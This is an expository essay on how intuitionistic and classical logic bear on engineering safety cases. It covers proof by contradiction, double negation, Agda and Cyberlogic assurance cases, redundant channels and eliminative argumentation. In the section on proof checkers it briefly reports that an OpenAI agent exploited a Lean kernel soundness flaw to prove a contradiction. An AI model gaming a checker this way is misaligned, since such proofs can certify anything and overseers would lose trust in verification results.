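# Intuitionistic and classical logic in safety arguments

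## Safety arguments and the two logics

A safety argument uses reasoning and evidence to try to show that an engineered system, such as a machine or computer program, will not cause unacceptable harm. Regulators in several industries ask for one before they let a system into service. The argument can conclude either that the system is safe or that it is not unsafe. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics and introductory courses, each conclusion follows from the other. Intuitionistic logic, which grew out of an early twentieth-century dispute over the foundations of mathematics, has stricter rules. They allow us to infer "not unsafe" from "safe", but do not generally allow the reverse.

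Suppose a manufacturer submits an industrial press for approval. Its engineers assumed that the press is unsafe, worked out what would follow, and found that this contradicted their tests and analyses. They therefore report that the press is not unsafe. The assessor has to sign a certificate saying that the press "is safe", and she asks whether the engineers have shown that or something weaker.

Robin Bloomfield (Adelard and City, University of London) and John Rushby (SRI) connected her question with the choice of logic in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and judging safety arguments. In a revised edition of May 2024, they spelled out the step at issue. Refuting "the system is unsafe" establishes "the system is not unsafe". Concluding from this that "the system is safe" requires double negation elimination, the rule that lets a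 reasoner remove a pair of "not"s. Classical logic has that rule for every statement, but intuitionistic logic does not.

### The parts of an assurance case

The modern form of the safety argument comes largely from Britain. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, recounts that the British nuclear industry had used "safety cases" since the 1950s, essentially as narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, engineers were preparing a case for a type of reactor with a computer-based emergency shutdown system. They had no good way to fit the computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. The offshore oil and gas industry followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988 and the official inquiry recommended safety cases.

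The general name for such a document is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has some critical property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The definition in *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a standard from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) for drawing these arguments as diagrams, ties the claim to "a defined application in a defined environment". A safety case for a press would therefore argue that it is safe for, say, stamping sheet metal in a factory with trained operators, rather than safe anywhere and for anyone.

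The top claim of an assurance case states the property that the case is meant to establish. A top claim about safety is usually too broad for one test to settle, so engineers divide it into subclaims, repeatedly if necessary, until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. Evidence is a record of what someone observed, measured or analysed, such as test results or a specialist's review. Bloomfield and Rushby count a result as only data until someone attaches it to a claim. An argument step connects a claim to the subclaims or evidence directly beneath it and includes a written justification of why they are enough. The steps usually form a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves.

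Rushby works through a small example from an earlier edition of the SCSC standard. It concerns an imaginary control system, which could be the controller of the press, and three hazards. A hazard is a condition or circumstance that could lead to harm. Rushby labels the three H1, H2 and H3 but doesn't describe them; for the press, H1 could be a stroke that starts while the guard is open. Slightly simplified, the case runs as follows.

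| Part of the case | What it states | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The control system is acceptably safe to operate | None directly; it rests on the four lines below |
| First subclaim | The design eliminates hazard H1 | Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design |
| Second subclaim | The probability of H2 is below one in a million per year | Fault-tree analysis, which works back from a failure to the faults that could produce it |
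| Third subclaim | The probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year | Fault-tree analysis |
| Assumption | H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards, and the worst outcomes of H2 and H3 have a stated severity | A description of the hazard analysis that the engineers carried out |

One argument step leads from the four lower lines to the top one. Its justification has to explain, among other things, why one in a million is rare enough for H2 and one in a thousand for H3, given how bad each could be. This kind of step, called a hazard decomposition, supports "the system is safe" by addressing each listed hazard in turn. Rushby counts it among the most common ways to structure an assurance argument.

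He also points out a flaw in this one. The step carries the label "deductive", which means that the premises, if true, guarantee the conclusion. They don't quite. The step takes the hazards one at a time and says nothing about combinations, and a press that copes with H2 alone and with H3 alone may still injure someone when both occur together. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby deal with such gaps by means of a side-claim, an extra claim that must hold if the subclaims are to entail the conclusion. For a hazard decomposition, the side-claim is that the engineers have identified all the hazards and have considered them both singly and in combination. Writing S for the side-claim and C1, C2 and C3 for the three subclaims, the whole step has the form:

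*If S and C1 and C2 and C3, then the system is safe.*

The side-claim needs its own argument and evidence. Under the SCSC standard, engineers may instead enter "All credible hazards have been identified" as an assumption, which the standard treats as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Either way, someone has to take responsibility for the completeness of the hazard list, which is difficult in itself.

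All the reasoning in the table moves from evidence to an affirmative conclusion. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) call this a positive argument in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* and regard it as the traditional form of an assurance case. The engineers in the press example may have used the same fault trees and tests, but they used them to refute the claim that the press is unsafe. Whether the two procedures reach the same conclusion depends on how one interprets "not" and "or".

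### What counts as a proof

In classical logic, every statement is either true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. Connecting words such as "or" work on these truth values, so "A or B" is true when at least one of A and B is true, regardless of how anyone came to know it.

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer objected to this picture in work he began publishing in 1907. He held that mathematical objects were constructions of the mind and did not exist independently of it, so he saw no sense in calling a statement true without a construction that proves it. His student Arend Heyting turned this way of reasoning into a formal system in 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic*, the usual explanation of that system today is the Proof Interpretation, also called the BHK interpretation after Brouwer, Heyting and the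 Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. It explains each connecting word by stating what a proof of a statement containing that word must consist of. The right-hand column below applies these explanations to the press, where the nearest thing to a proof is a subargument that ends in evidence.

| Statement | What a proof of it consists of | For the press |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A proof of A and a proof of B | "The guard closes and the brake holds": one demonstration for the guard and one for the brake |
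| A or B | A proof of A or a proof of B, together with the information which of the two it is | "The guard or the brake prevents the injury": a demonstration for one of them, by name |
| If A, then B | A method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B | "If the guard opens, the motor stops": a way to get from any demonstration that the guard is open to one that the motor has stopped |
| Not A | A method that turns any proof of A into a contradiction | "The motor does not run while the guard is open": a derivation of a contradiction from the supposition that it does |
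| A holds for all x | A method that yields, for whatever x one picks, a proof that A holds for x | "The press is stable at all speeds": a method that covers whichever speed the assessor names |
| A holds for some x | A particular x and a proof that A holds for it | "At some speed the frame cracks": a speed, and a demonstration that the frame cracks at it |

The intuitionistic readings of "or" and "some" depart furthest from classical usage. The encyclopedia article *Intuitionism and Intuitionistic Logic* glosses the classical "or" as something like "it is φ or ψ but I don't know which". Under the proof interpretation, that is not enough to assert "φ or ψ". The requirement for "some" is equally strict. Suppose an engineer refutes the claim that the frame holds at every speed. In classical logic, it follows that there is a speed at which the frame does not hold. An intuitionist needs a way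 to find that speed before asserting that it exists, and the refutation may not provide one.

The table gives "not" no independent meaning, because "not A" is short for "A leads to a contradiction". Someone who supposes A, derives a contradiction and concludes "not A" has therefore done what the definition requires, and both intuitionists and classical logicians accept this form of proof by contradiction. They disagree about whether someone who supposes "not A" and derives a contradiction can conclude A.

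### Excluded middle

The principle of excluded middle states that "A or not A" holds for every statement A. On the classical account, this follows immediately because A is either true or false. On the proof interpretation, a person who asserts the principle claims to have a general method that produces, for any statement, either a proof of it or a derivation of a contradiction from it. The table provides no such method.

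Many statements can be settled by a known method. Anybody can find out whether 7,919 is prime by looking for a divisor between 1 and 7,919, so "7,919 is prime or it is not" holds intuitionistically as well as classically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* reports Brouwer's 1908 diagnosis that mathematicians had abstracted excluded middle from finite situations like this one and then extended it, without justification, to infinite collections. Its example uses twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. To find out whether there is a pair above some given number, one can go through the larger numbers in order. If there is a pair, the search will reach it. If there is none, the search will go on forever without establishing that. Several of Brouwer's own examples relied on problems that mathematicians have since solved, including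 Fermat's Last Theorem, but his objection was to the general principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*, he held that asserting excluded middle amounts to claiming that every mathematical problem has a solution.

A well-known short proof gives an example of reasoning with the principle. It shows that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a raised to the power b is rational. A rational number is a ratio of two whole numbers, and √2 is irrational. Let c be √2 raised to the power √2. Either c is rational or it is not.

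- If c is rational, take a = √2 and b = √2. Then a^b is c, which is rational.
- If c is not rational, take a = c and b = √2. Then a^b is √2 raised to the power √2 × √2, that is, √2 squared, which is 2.

Both cases give a suitable pair, so the theorem holds classically. But the proof leaves two candidate pairs and no way to choose between them, because it uses excluded middle to assert that c is either rational or not, without establishing which. Logicians call such a proof non-constructive. Intuitionists still accept the theorem, because another proof gives a specific pair. Let a be √2 and let b be the number for which 2^b = 9. Then a^b is the square root of 9, which is 3. The number b is irrational because if it were a ratio p/q of positive whole numbers, then 2^p would equal 9^q, which is impossible since 2^p is even and 9^q is odd.

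Intuitionists do not assert excluded middle as a general principle, but they do not think it false either. They could not consistently say of any statement that neither it nor its negation holds, because "not-not-(A or not-A)" is provable without any classical principle. Suppose that "A or not-A" leads to a contradiction. Then A also leads to a contradiction, since A implies "A or not-A". So we have not-A. But not-A also implies "A or not-A", so the supposition is itself contradictory.

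### Double negation

The press engineers would have to rely on the remaining rule, double negation elimination, which allows one to infer A from not-not-A. The converse, inferring not-not-A from A, is valid in both logics, because a proof of A together with a proof of not-A would give a contradiction. The elimination rule is stronger, because in intuitionistic logic a proof of not-not-A shows only that A cannot be refuted, which is not the same as proving A.

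As a general rule, open to use on any statement whatever, double negation elimination is equivalent to excluded middle.

To derive double negation elimination from excluded middle, suppose not-not-A. By excluded middle, either A or not-A holds. If A holds, the proof is done. If not-A holds, it contradicts not-not-A, and A follows because anything follows from a contradiction in both logics.

Conversely, double negation elimination implies excluded middle. The argument at the end of the last section proved not-not-(A or not-A) for any A, and double negation elimination reduces this to A or not-A.

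The second half applies the rule to the compound statement "A or not-A", not to A itself. This matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, excluded middle and double negation elimination are equivalent as general principles but not for single statements. If a particular A satisfies excluded middle, then A follows from not-not-A, but that inference can also hold for an A that does not satisfy excluded middle. An assessor could thus have grounds for inferring "safe" from "not unsafe" for one press without being committed to the claim that the press is either safe or unsafe, let alone to excluded middle for every statement.

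The step is also valid in intuitionistic logic for a large class of statements. Brouwer proved in 1923 that three negations are equivalent to one. The part of this result that removes negations goes as follows.

1. Assume not-not-not-A.
2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that A holds.
3. Then not-not-A holds, because A together with not-A would be a contradiction.
4. But not-not-A contradicts line 1.
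5. So the supposition in line 2 leads to a contradiction, and that is what not-A means.

This proof uses neither excluded middle nor double negation elimination. (Going back from not-A to not-not-not-A adds two negations, which both logics allow.) Suppose "safe" is itself a negative claim, such as that the press does not injure anyone in normal use. Then "unsafe", understood as "not safe", contains two negations, and "not unsafe" contains three. These reduce to one, so an assessor who has shown that the press is not unsafe can certify it as safe on intuitionistic grounds. If "safe" is a positive claim, the law does not justify this step.

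### Three views on how to argue for safety

There are three main views on how engineers should argue that a system is safe. On the constructive view, the argument should establish "the system is safe" directly, by steps that hold in intuitionistic logic. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) describes a software tool built around the idea that an assurance case is a proof in such a logic. On the refutational view, which Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein developed under the name eliminative argumentation, engineers should try to refute "the system is unsafe" by finding and eliminating the reasons it might be true. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend classical logic, with an informal preference for positive claims.

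## The case for constructive safety arguments

An assessor cannot directly observe whether a press is safe and can only examine what its engineers have shown about it. Supporters of constructive arguments want the logic of the case to reflect this limit, so that each claim means no more than what somebody could demonstrate. Two groups have built working systems this way. In Japan, Makoto Takeyama and Yoshiki Kinoshita wrote assurance cases as computer programs, and Harald Ruess and Natarajan Shankar designed a logic for digitally signed evidence. Both groups chose intuitionistic logic mostly for practical reasons.

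### Assurance cases written in Agda

In *Assurance Case as a Proof in a Theory*, Takeyama and Kinoshita (2012) treat an assurance case as a formal theory paired with a proof of the top claim within that theory. The theory fixes the vocabulary and the basic assumptions about the system. They write both parts in Agda, a language for programs and proofs based on constructive type theory. In Agda, every proposition is a type, like "number" or "text" in ordinary programming, and a proof of the proposition is a program of that type. Compound statements follow the Proof Interpretation, so a proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, and a proof of "if A, then B" is a function from proofs of A to proofs of B. Agda's type checker reports an error when an engineer omits a proof that a step needs, just as it does when a programmer passes text to a function that needs a number.

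The two men later applied the idea at Kanagawa University, to systems that have to keep running while their purpose and surroundings change. Kanagawa University's *オープンシステム・ディペンダビリティのための形式アシュランスケース・フレームワーク* (2016), the report on that project, explains that they wanted a machine to check assurance cases because the cases are long, a trivial slip in logic can make a whole document meaningless, and people find it hard to check every detail. A study by Greenwell and colleagues, cited in Rushby's *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (2013), gives some support to this worry. It found logical fallacies in all three of the industrial safety cases it examined, and the two reviewers who read each case differed considerably in the flaws they noticed.

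The Kanagawa framework splits its top claim into three parts. Translated from the Japanese and with shorter names, the code for that step is:

```
Dependable = Always (NormalOperation and ChangeResponse and FailureResponse)

split : Always NormalOperation → Always ChangeResponse
        → Always FailureResponse → Dependable
split p q r t = (p t , q t , r t)
```

"Always P" is the type of functions that take any time t and return a proof that P holds at t. The first line defines the top claim that, at every time, normal operation, the response to changes and the response to failures are all in order. The line that begins "split :" states the argument step, which takes a proof of each part and returns a proof of the whole. The last line proves the step. It takes the three proofs p, q and r and a time t, applies each proof to t, and returns the three results together. If the writer forgot "r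 t", the result would have only two of the claim's three components, and Agda would reject the file.

A later definition in the framework is a stronger argument for constructive logic. It expresses the claim that the operators can detect a failure or its early signs. A sign is present if either the service level is out of range or the state of the system shows a precursor of failure. The framework defines "we can detect it" to mean that this property is *decidable*. In Agda, this means there is a function that takes any state of the system and returns either a proof that the sign is present or a proof that it is absent.

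In classical logic, "the sign is present or it is absent" is true of every state, whether or not anyone has installed a sensor, so it would be worthless as a formal version of "we can detect failures". In Agda, nobody can prove the same statement without supplying a procedure that decides which is the case. The engineers therefore have to prove excluded middle for this property rather than assume it. A classical logician can make the same demand, but only by mentioning the procedure explicitly, as in "there is a detector whose output is correct for every state". An author who forgets to mention it will write a trivially true claim that looks like a safety property.

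The type checker does not establish that the assumptions are true. In its next step, the framework assumes that normal operation is in order if the staff carry out their routine duties and the monitoring of both changes and failures works. The code introduces this step with the keyword "postulate", so Agda accepts it without proof. The framework treats evidence in a similar way. Its type for an audit result is a function from a set of documents (the design, the development history, the test report and the operating records) to a proof that some feature of the system works. Agda checks that all the documents are there and that the audit concerns the right feature. People have to judge whether the test report justifies the auditor's conclusion.

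Once a proof has passed the checker, a critic has little to gain by attacking the reasoning and has to attack the theory instead, for instance by pointing to an assumption that no longer holds. Takeyama and Kinoshita want such rebuttals to express the changes and vagueness in modern systems, and they argue that stating the presumptions separately makes rebuttals easier to formulate. They only sketch how to do it. In type theory, the obvious way to rebut a claim C is to prove not-C, by giving a function that turns any proof of C into a contradiction. But a theory that yields both C and not-C proves everything, so the two parties can't keep both proofs and weigh them, and one party has to withdraw an assumption.

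The Kanagawa project also tried the framework with a car-parts manufacturer and with the city of Hiratsuka, where the researchers limited their work on the disaster plan to the emergency water supply. Specialists in the two fields found formal cases too difficult to write, and the researchers, who could write them, did not know the fields. Kanagawa University concedes that this made it hard to evaluate the framework in use. If few engineers can write a formal case, few assessors may be able to read one, and that possibility weakens the claim that constructive cases show the assessor the evidence.

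### Proof checkers and their logics

Most of the benefits of machine checking in the Agda work do not depend on constructive logic. Rushby formalised the control-system example with hazards H1, H2 and H3 in PVS, a verification system that uses classical logic. This immediately revealed that a paragraph about the software's development standards did not connect with the rest of the argument. He also accommodated objections simply, by replacing each premise p with "if there is no defeater for p, then p", where a defeater is a recorded doubt. A reviewer can switch a defeater on, see which conclusions no longer follow, and repair the argument.

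Rushby distinguishes logic doubt, which concerns the reasoning, from epistemic doubt, which concerns the accuracy and completeness of what the engineers know. A proof checker, whether Agda or PVS, can largely eliminate logic doubt but does not reduce epistemic doubt. Rushby gives the example of the premise "these are all the hazards", which has to be justified outside the proof.

Newer work uses Rocq, a constructive proof assistant until recently called Coq. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that it has been used to prove the four-colour theorem and to build a verified compiler for the programming language C. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Accord, a framework in which large language models write specifications and proofs for C libraries and Rocq checks them. The paper calls the result a machine-checked assurance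 case. Under stated assumptions, it established memory safety, meaning no invalid memory accesses, for 259 functions in seven case studies. Human reviewers then spent ten minutes to eight hours on each case study, judging whether the specifications matched what the libraries were supposed to do.

An example from Li and colleagues, a function that adds an element to a list, bears on the constructive view. The first specification stated only that the memory afterwards holds *some* list, and the proof succeeded with the actual list as the witness. But another function may run only if the list is not too long, and nobody can work out the length of "some list". The witness appeared in the proof but not in the claim that the next step relied on. An engineer who wants the benefit of a constructive proof therefore has to write the witness into the claim or make sure that later readers consult the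 proof. Li and colleagues base their case for the method on machine checking, and use a constructive tool without arguing for its logic.

Lean, the proof assistant used in most current work on AI-written proofs, also has a constructive core, although its mathematical library uses classical principles freely. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes Rushby's point about Lean, that a certificate shows that the statement in the file is a theorem, and that a proof of safety is a proof about a model of how the system runs. It also reports errors in the checker. Lean 4.32.1 fixed a flaw in the kernel, the small core program that checks every proof, which people had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness flaws, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to build two separate proofs of a contradiction. In either logic, a proof of a contradiction can be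 used to prove that any press is safe.

### Signed evidence in Cyberlogic

Few safety cases rest on the work of a single team. A laboratory may test the brake while a supplier vouches for the controller, and the assessor has to decide which claims to accept from each. In *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic*, Ruess and Shankar (2023) describe a logic for such situations, which they first presented in 2003. It adds two operators to intuitionistic predicate logic, the version of intuitionistic logic with "all" and "some".

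The first operator expresses attestation. "K ▷ A" means that K attests to A, where K is a person or organisation with a pair of cryptographic keys. K signs the statement A with its private key. The resulting certificate counts as a proof of "K ▷ A", because anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that K signed A. It does not count as a proof of A. To get from "the laboratory attests that the brake holds" to "the brake holds", the argument needs a further premise that gives the laboratory authority on the subject:

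*If the laboratory attests that the brake holds, then the brake holds.*

In an ordinary safety case this premise usually goes unstated. In Cyberlogic it has to appear, and a sceptical assessor can reject it.

Ruess and Shankar use an example about medical records to show how certificates enter a proof. Hospital A needs evidence that a doctor, Alice, may read the records of a patient, Peter. Under A's rules, a patient's doctor may read the patient's records, and A accepts another hospital's word on who someone's doctor is. The search for a proof works backwards through these rules and passes the questions that A cannot answer to others. Hospital B attests that Alice is Peter's doctor, and A accepts B as a hospital because both B and a third hospital, C, attest that it is one. The finished proof is a nested record of every rule and attestation used. Whoever guards Peter's records can check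 the proof without repeating the search.

The second operator, for knowledge, marks a statement as derivable from what a given group of parties knows. Ruess and Shankar use it to write a rule that a safety assessor could use almost unchanged. K may declare that everything is in order if the non-critical parts pass on information from anybody, and the critical parts pass on information from K itself or one trusted party. They also show how to date a certificate and how to make it depend on the signer's authority not having been revoked. A safety case needs something similar when a laboratory loses its accreditation.

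Ruess and Shankar choose intuitionistic logic because they want proofs to be built from evidence. Under the Proof Interpretation, certificates for simple statements can be combined to prove compound ones. A pair of certificates proves an "and", and one certificate with a label showing which side it supports proves an "or". Excluded middle would let someone assert "the brake holds or it does not" without a signed certificate for either side. However, a checker needs access to the rules of everyone involved, which suppliers may prefer to keep private, and the records can grow very large. Ruess and Shankar propose the logic for transactions that require evidence, and their report lists safety cases as one of several applications.

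Under one law of attestation, if K attests to A or K attests to B, then K attests to "A or B". The reverse does not hold, although Ruess and Shankar's slides from 2003 still included the law in both directions. A laboratory may therefore be able to sign "one of these two brakes works" but not be able to sign for either brake individually, which is the hardest example for the constructive view.

### Two redundant channels

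Intuitionistic logic has the disjunction property, which means that whenever "A or B" is provable without premises, either A is provable or B is. Classical logic lacks this property, and the earlier proof about irrational powers relied on an "or" without establishing either side. Engineers install redundant equipment so that they don't have to know which part will work. This weakens the property's initial appeal to an assessor, which is that an engineer who claims "the guard or the brake prevents the injury" has to say which one does.

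Suppose that a press has two brake channels, A and B, and that either one is enough to stop it. The designer is confident that at least one will work whenever an operator needs it. She can't say which. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss a system of this kind and ask whether its safety should rest on the subclaim "A is working correctly or B is working correctly", with an argument step that needs only one of the two. They reject this, because the developers could then argue for A alone and stop. In its place they propose three subclaims, joined by "and":

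- A and B are both working correctly.
- A alone is working correctly.
- B alone is working correctly.

The first is there because two working channels might interfere with each other. The authors accept an "or" step in a positive argument only when the case is a template for several products, each of which will use one of the branches. In their example, a light will last long enough because the bulb is an LED or because its label guarantees a long life.

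The three subclaims cannot all be literally true, since "both are working" excludes "A alone is working". They make sense as conditional claims: the system is safe when both channels work, when only A works, and when only B works. The argument then also needs the claim that one of these situations always holds, which is "A works or B works" again. In Assurance 2.0 this would be a side-claim. The proposal ensures that developers examine every case, but it moves the "or" to another part of the argument.

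This is harmless in classical logic, but for an intuitionist, whether it is harmless depends on the evidence. A designer will typically have a common-cause analysis showing that nothing plausible can disable both channels at once, which refutes "A fails and B fails". Classical logic allows the designer to conclude from this that A works or B works, but intuitionistic logic does not.

1. The channels do not both fail.
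2. If A works, the system is safe, and if B works, the system is safe.
3. Suppose that the system is not safe.
4. Then A is not working, because line 2 would make the system safe if it were. For the same reason, B is not working.
5. This contradicts line 1, so the system is not unsafe.

Like the engineers of the first press, the designer of a redundant brake can therefore conclude only "not unsafe". Many assessors would find that perverse, because redundancy is one of the most respected ways to make a machine safe.

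An intuitionist has two replies. The first is to test the channels. If each has a self-test that can determine at any moment whether it works, line 1 does yield "A works or B works", with the name of a working channel. The claim "At every moment, A or B works" requires the designer to have a method that names a working channel for each moment, not to pick one in advance for the whole life of the press. "Always" in the Agda code likewise stands for a function of time. A monitor on the running press could provide such a method.

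The other reply is that the disjunction property concerns proofs without premises. An intuitionist may take "A works or B works" as a premise, perhaps because a laboratory signed it, and then reason by cases. From this premise one can prove the disjunction but neither "A works" nor "B works". Intuitionistic logic allows such a premise, but some of the tools do not. In the programs that Ruess and Shankar run, a rule can conclude only a single simple statement or attestation, so a search for "A or B" succeeds only by finding a proof of A or a proof of B.

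Bloomfield and colleagues' tool works in a similar way, although they reason classically. It marks the conclusion of an "or" step as true if the side-claim and at least one subclaim are true, and otherwise as unsupported. The redundant brake is therefore a weaker objection to constructive logic than it first seems. Constructive logic still requires the designer to add a self-test or accept a disjunctive premise, though, and classical logic requires neither.

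### Intuitionism outside mathematics

Brouwer's case for intuitionistic logic rested on his view that mathematical objects are constructions of the mind. A press is not, so anyone who wants intuitionistic logic for presses needs a different reason. The British philosopher Michael Dummett offered one based on language, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic logic and antirealism* (1998) summarises. Classical logic depends on bivalence, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. To justify bivalence, one would have to explain a sentence's meaning by conditions that either hold or do not, whether or not anyone can find out. But speakers must be able to show one another that they know what a sentence means, and Dummett argued that nobody could show a grasp of such conditions. If he is right, meaning cannot in general consist in them, and bivalence loses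 its direct justification.

The argument also applies outside mathematics. An assessor cannot check every condition a press could meet, but she can show that she recognises a good case for the claim that it is safe under all of them. On Dummett's account, her understanding of that claim must consist of abilities like this. The philosopher Neil Tennant developed this position further in *The Taming of the True* (1997), where he defended it for empirical as well as mathematical statements. The logic he defended with it also gives up the rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

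The constructive view of safety cases doesn't need Dummett's conclusion, which won't persuade most engineers. They think that a weld is either cracked or not, whatever anyone can find out about it, and a philosophical theory of meaning is a weak reason to tell them otherwise. One can believe that every weld is cracked or sound and still want the written case to record only what somebody has shown. This more modest position seems to be the one that fits the Agda and Cyberlogic work. It is also close to the advice of Niels Voorneveld, a researcher at the Estonian company Cybernetica. His *Logic and trust* recommends constructive logic to people who build security-sensitive systems and calls it "the language of making guarantees". He is the group's most explicit advocate of constructive logic, though for security and not for safety cases.

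Negation is a problem for a logic meant to record what evidence shows, because tests and inspections can count against a claim but seldom reduce it to a mathematical contradiction. In *A Formalisation of Constructive Evidence-Based Reasoning*, Agudelo-Agudelo and Carnielli (2025) object that intuitionistic logic treats truth and falsity unequally. One can prove a statement true directly, but can prove it false only by showing that its truth is impossible. Their own logic has one kind of evidence for accepting a statement and another for rejecting it, and it explains connectives such as "and" in terms of both. Accepting "the guard closes and the brake holds" requires evidence for both parts. Rejecting it requires evidence against a specific part, whereas in intuitionistic logic one can refute the combined statement without knowing which part fails.

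They have databases and the web in mind, where information is often missing or contradictory, but the same is true of many safety files. If nobody has tested a component, there is no evidence either way, and excluded middle fails. If two laboratories report opposite results, there is evidence both ways, but in this logic one cannot infer whatever one likes from the conflict. They argue that classical logic handles neither situation well, because excluded middle, applied to information, amounts to saying that the information is complete.

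Their negation also differs from the intuitionistic one in allowing double negation elimination, the step that the press engineers need. Evidence for rejecting "not A" is by definition evidence for accepting A, but excluded middle still does not hold. This is consistent with the earlier proof that the two principles are equivalent, because that proof took "not A" to mean that A leads to a contradiction. Agudelo-Agudelo and Carnielli keep that kind of negation as well, reading it as "A cannot be true", and it does not allow the step, because showing that A cannot be false does not prove A. On their account, the assessor would have to ask how the engineers refuted "the press is unsafe". If they have direct evidence against it, they have evidence that the press is safe. If they only derived a contradiction from it, they have shown that the press cannot be unsafe, but they still have to show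 that it is safe.

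## The case for refuting the claim that a system is unsafe

Supporters of refutational arguments think that the press engineers were right to start by supposing that the press was unsafe. Engineers who set out to show that a press is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, but if they suppose that it is unsafe, they have to work out how it could injure an operator. This reason for refutation is about engineers' habits and does not depend on any view about double negation.

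Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) laid the basis for the method in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, written at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They wanted to explain how much confidence an assurance case deserves, and why. They drew on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Philosophers call this eliminative induction, and L. Jonathan Cohen later built a system of probabilities on it. In an assurance case, it means that confidence in a claim grows only as engineers identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it, which are called defeaters.

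### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough and his co-authors borrowed their defeaters from philosophers who study arguments that are convincing but not conclusive. One example, adapted from Stephen Toulmin, is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. It relies on evidence (his birthplace) and a rule (people born in Bermuda are British citizens). The last column of the table applies the same scheme to the claim that the press's motor stops when the guard opens, where the evidence is that the motor stopped in every test.

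| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Harry | The press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | He renounced his citizenship | A relay sticks and keeps the motor running |
| Undermining | The evidence | He was really born in London | The tests used an earlier version of the controller |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | His parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda | The tests left out the highest speed |

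Only a rebutting defeater implies that the claim is false. If Harry was born in London, or to foreign parents, he may still be a British citizen, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so. The method therefore requires engineers to refute "the press is unsafe" and also to defend the evidence and reasoning they used to refute it.

### Counting doubts

*Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, applies the method to the keypad of a medical device. The claim in the example is that the design has dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. The paper lists three rebutting defeaters: a user might press two keys at once, users might read the markings differently, and one press might register twice. It adds an undercutting defeater, that the list of design errors might be incomplete.

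They then developed the doubt about the markings. Two pieces of evidence counted against it, and each raised doubts of its own.

| Evidence | Doubt about it | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|
| Design review found no ambiguous markings | The reviewers looked at an outdated design | Yes |
| | The review process was deficient | Yes |
| Logs show no user errors | The logs are inaccurate | Yes |
| | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Yes |
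| | The users were not typical | No |
| | The conditions of use were not typical | No |

One could also doubt the reviewers' training, then the people who trained them, and so on without end. Goodenough and colleagues accept that doubt can continue this way in principle, but in practice a branch may stop when its last claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt is credible. They stopped the branch about the review at the claim that the review had followed accepted practice. This is a judgement, and another team might have questioned whether accepted practice is good enough.

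Confidence is then the number of doubts eliminated at the ends of the branches, out of the total. Four of the six have been eliminated, so confidence in the markings is 4|6, read "four out of six". Cohen calls this a Baconian probability. It cannot be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts remaining and 1|2 leaves one. A value of 0|6 means that nobody has eliminated any of the doubts yet, not that the claim is false.

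The 2012 report compares this with ordinary probability, using the example of a program with four blocks of code. Each block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error so gross that running the block would reveal it. Before any test, the probability that the program has no such error is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises it to 0.999, which looks like a small gain, but raises the Baconian count from 0|4 to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues think the count better shows what the test contributed.

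They also point out the method's main weakness, which is that the result depends on how the author divides the argument. The program has only two paths from start to finish, and if the engineers argue path by path, the same test gives 1|2. The count therefore can't be used to compare two cases. It also gives every doubt the same weight, however likely. Someone who lists a single easy doubt and eliminates it gets 1|1, or "total confidence", and ranks above a more thorough colleague with 4|6. The list of remaining doubts is more informative than the count, and the method's inventors say they care mainly about those doubts.

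Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, replaced the count with four levels of confidence (unknown, low, moderate and high). Whoever writes the case must explain why a given combination of evidence justifies its level. In their example of a sorting routine, code inspection and unit tests together justify moderate confidence, and adding a formal proof raises it to high.

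### Confirmation bias

The main argument for the method is that it counters confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Diemert and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official investigation found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for thirty years. They thought they were documenting what they already knew, and the work became a "tickbox" exercise. Diemert and colleagues add that the usual notations do little to encourage engineers to write down doubts. In eliminative argumentation, each doubt appears in the diagram, where somebody has to answer it or label it a residual doubt that managers and regulators can see.

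The method also changes how engineers choose evidence. In a positive argument, a test seems to help just because it passed. For Goodenough and colleagues, a passed test adds no support until someone can name the doubt it removes. An engineer who has to name that doubt may notice that the fifth test removes the same doubt as the first four.

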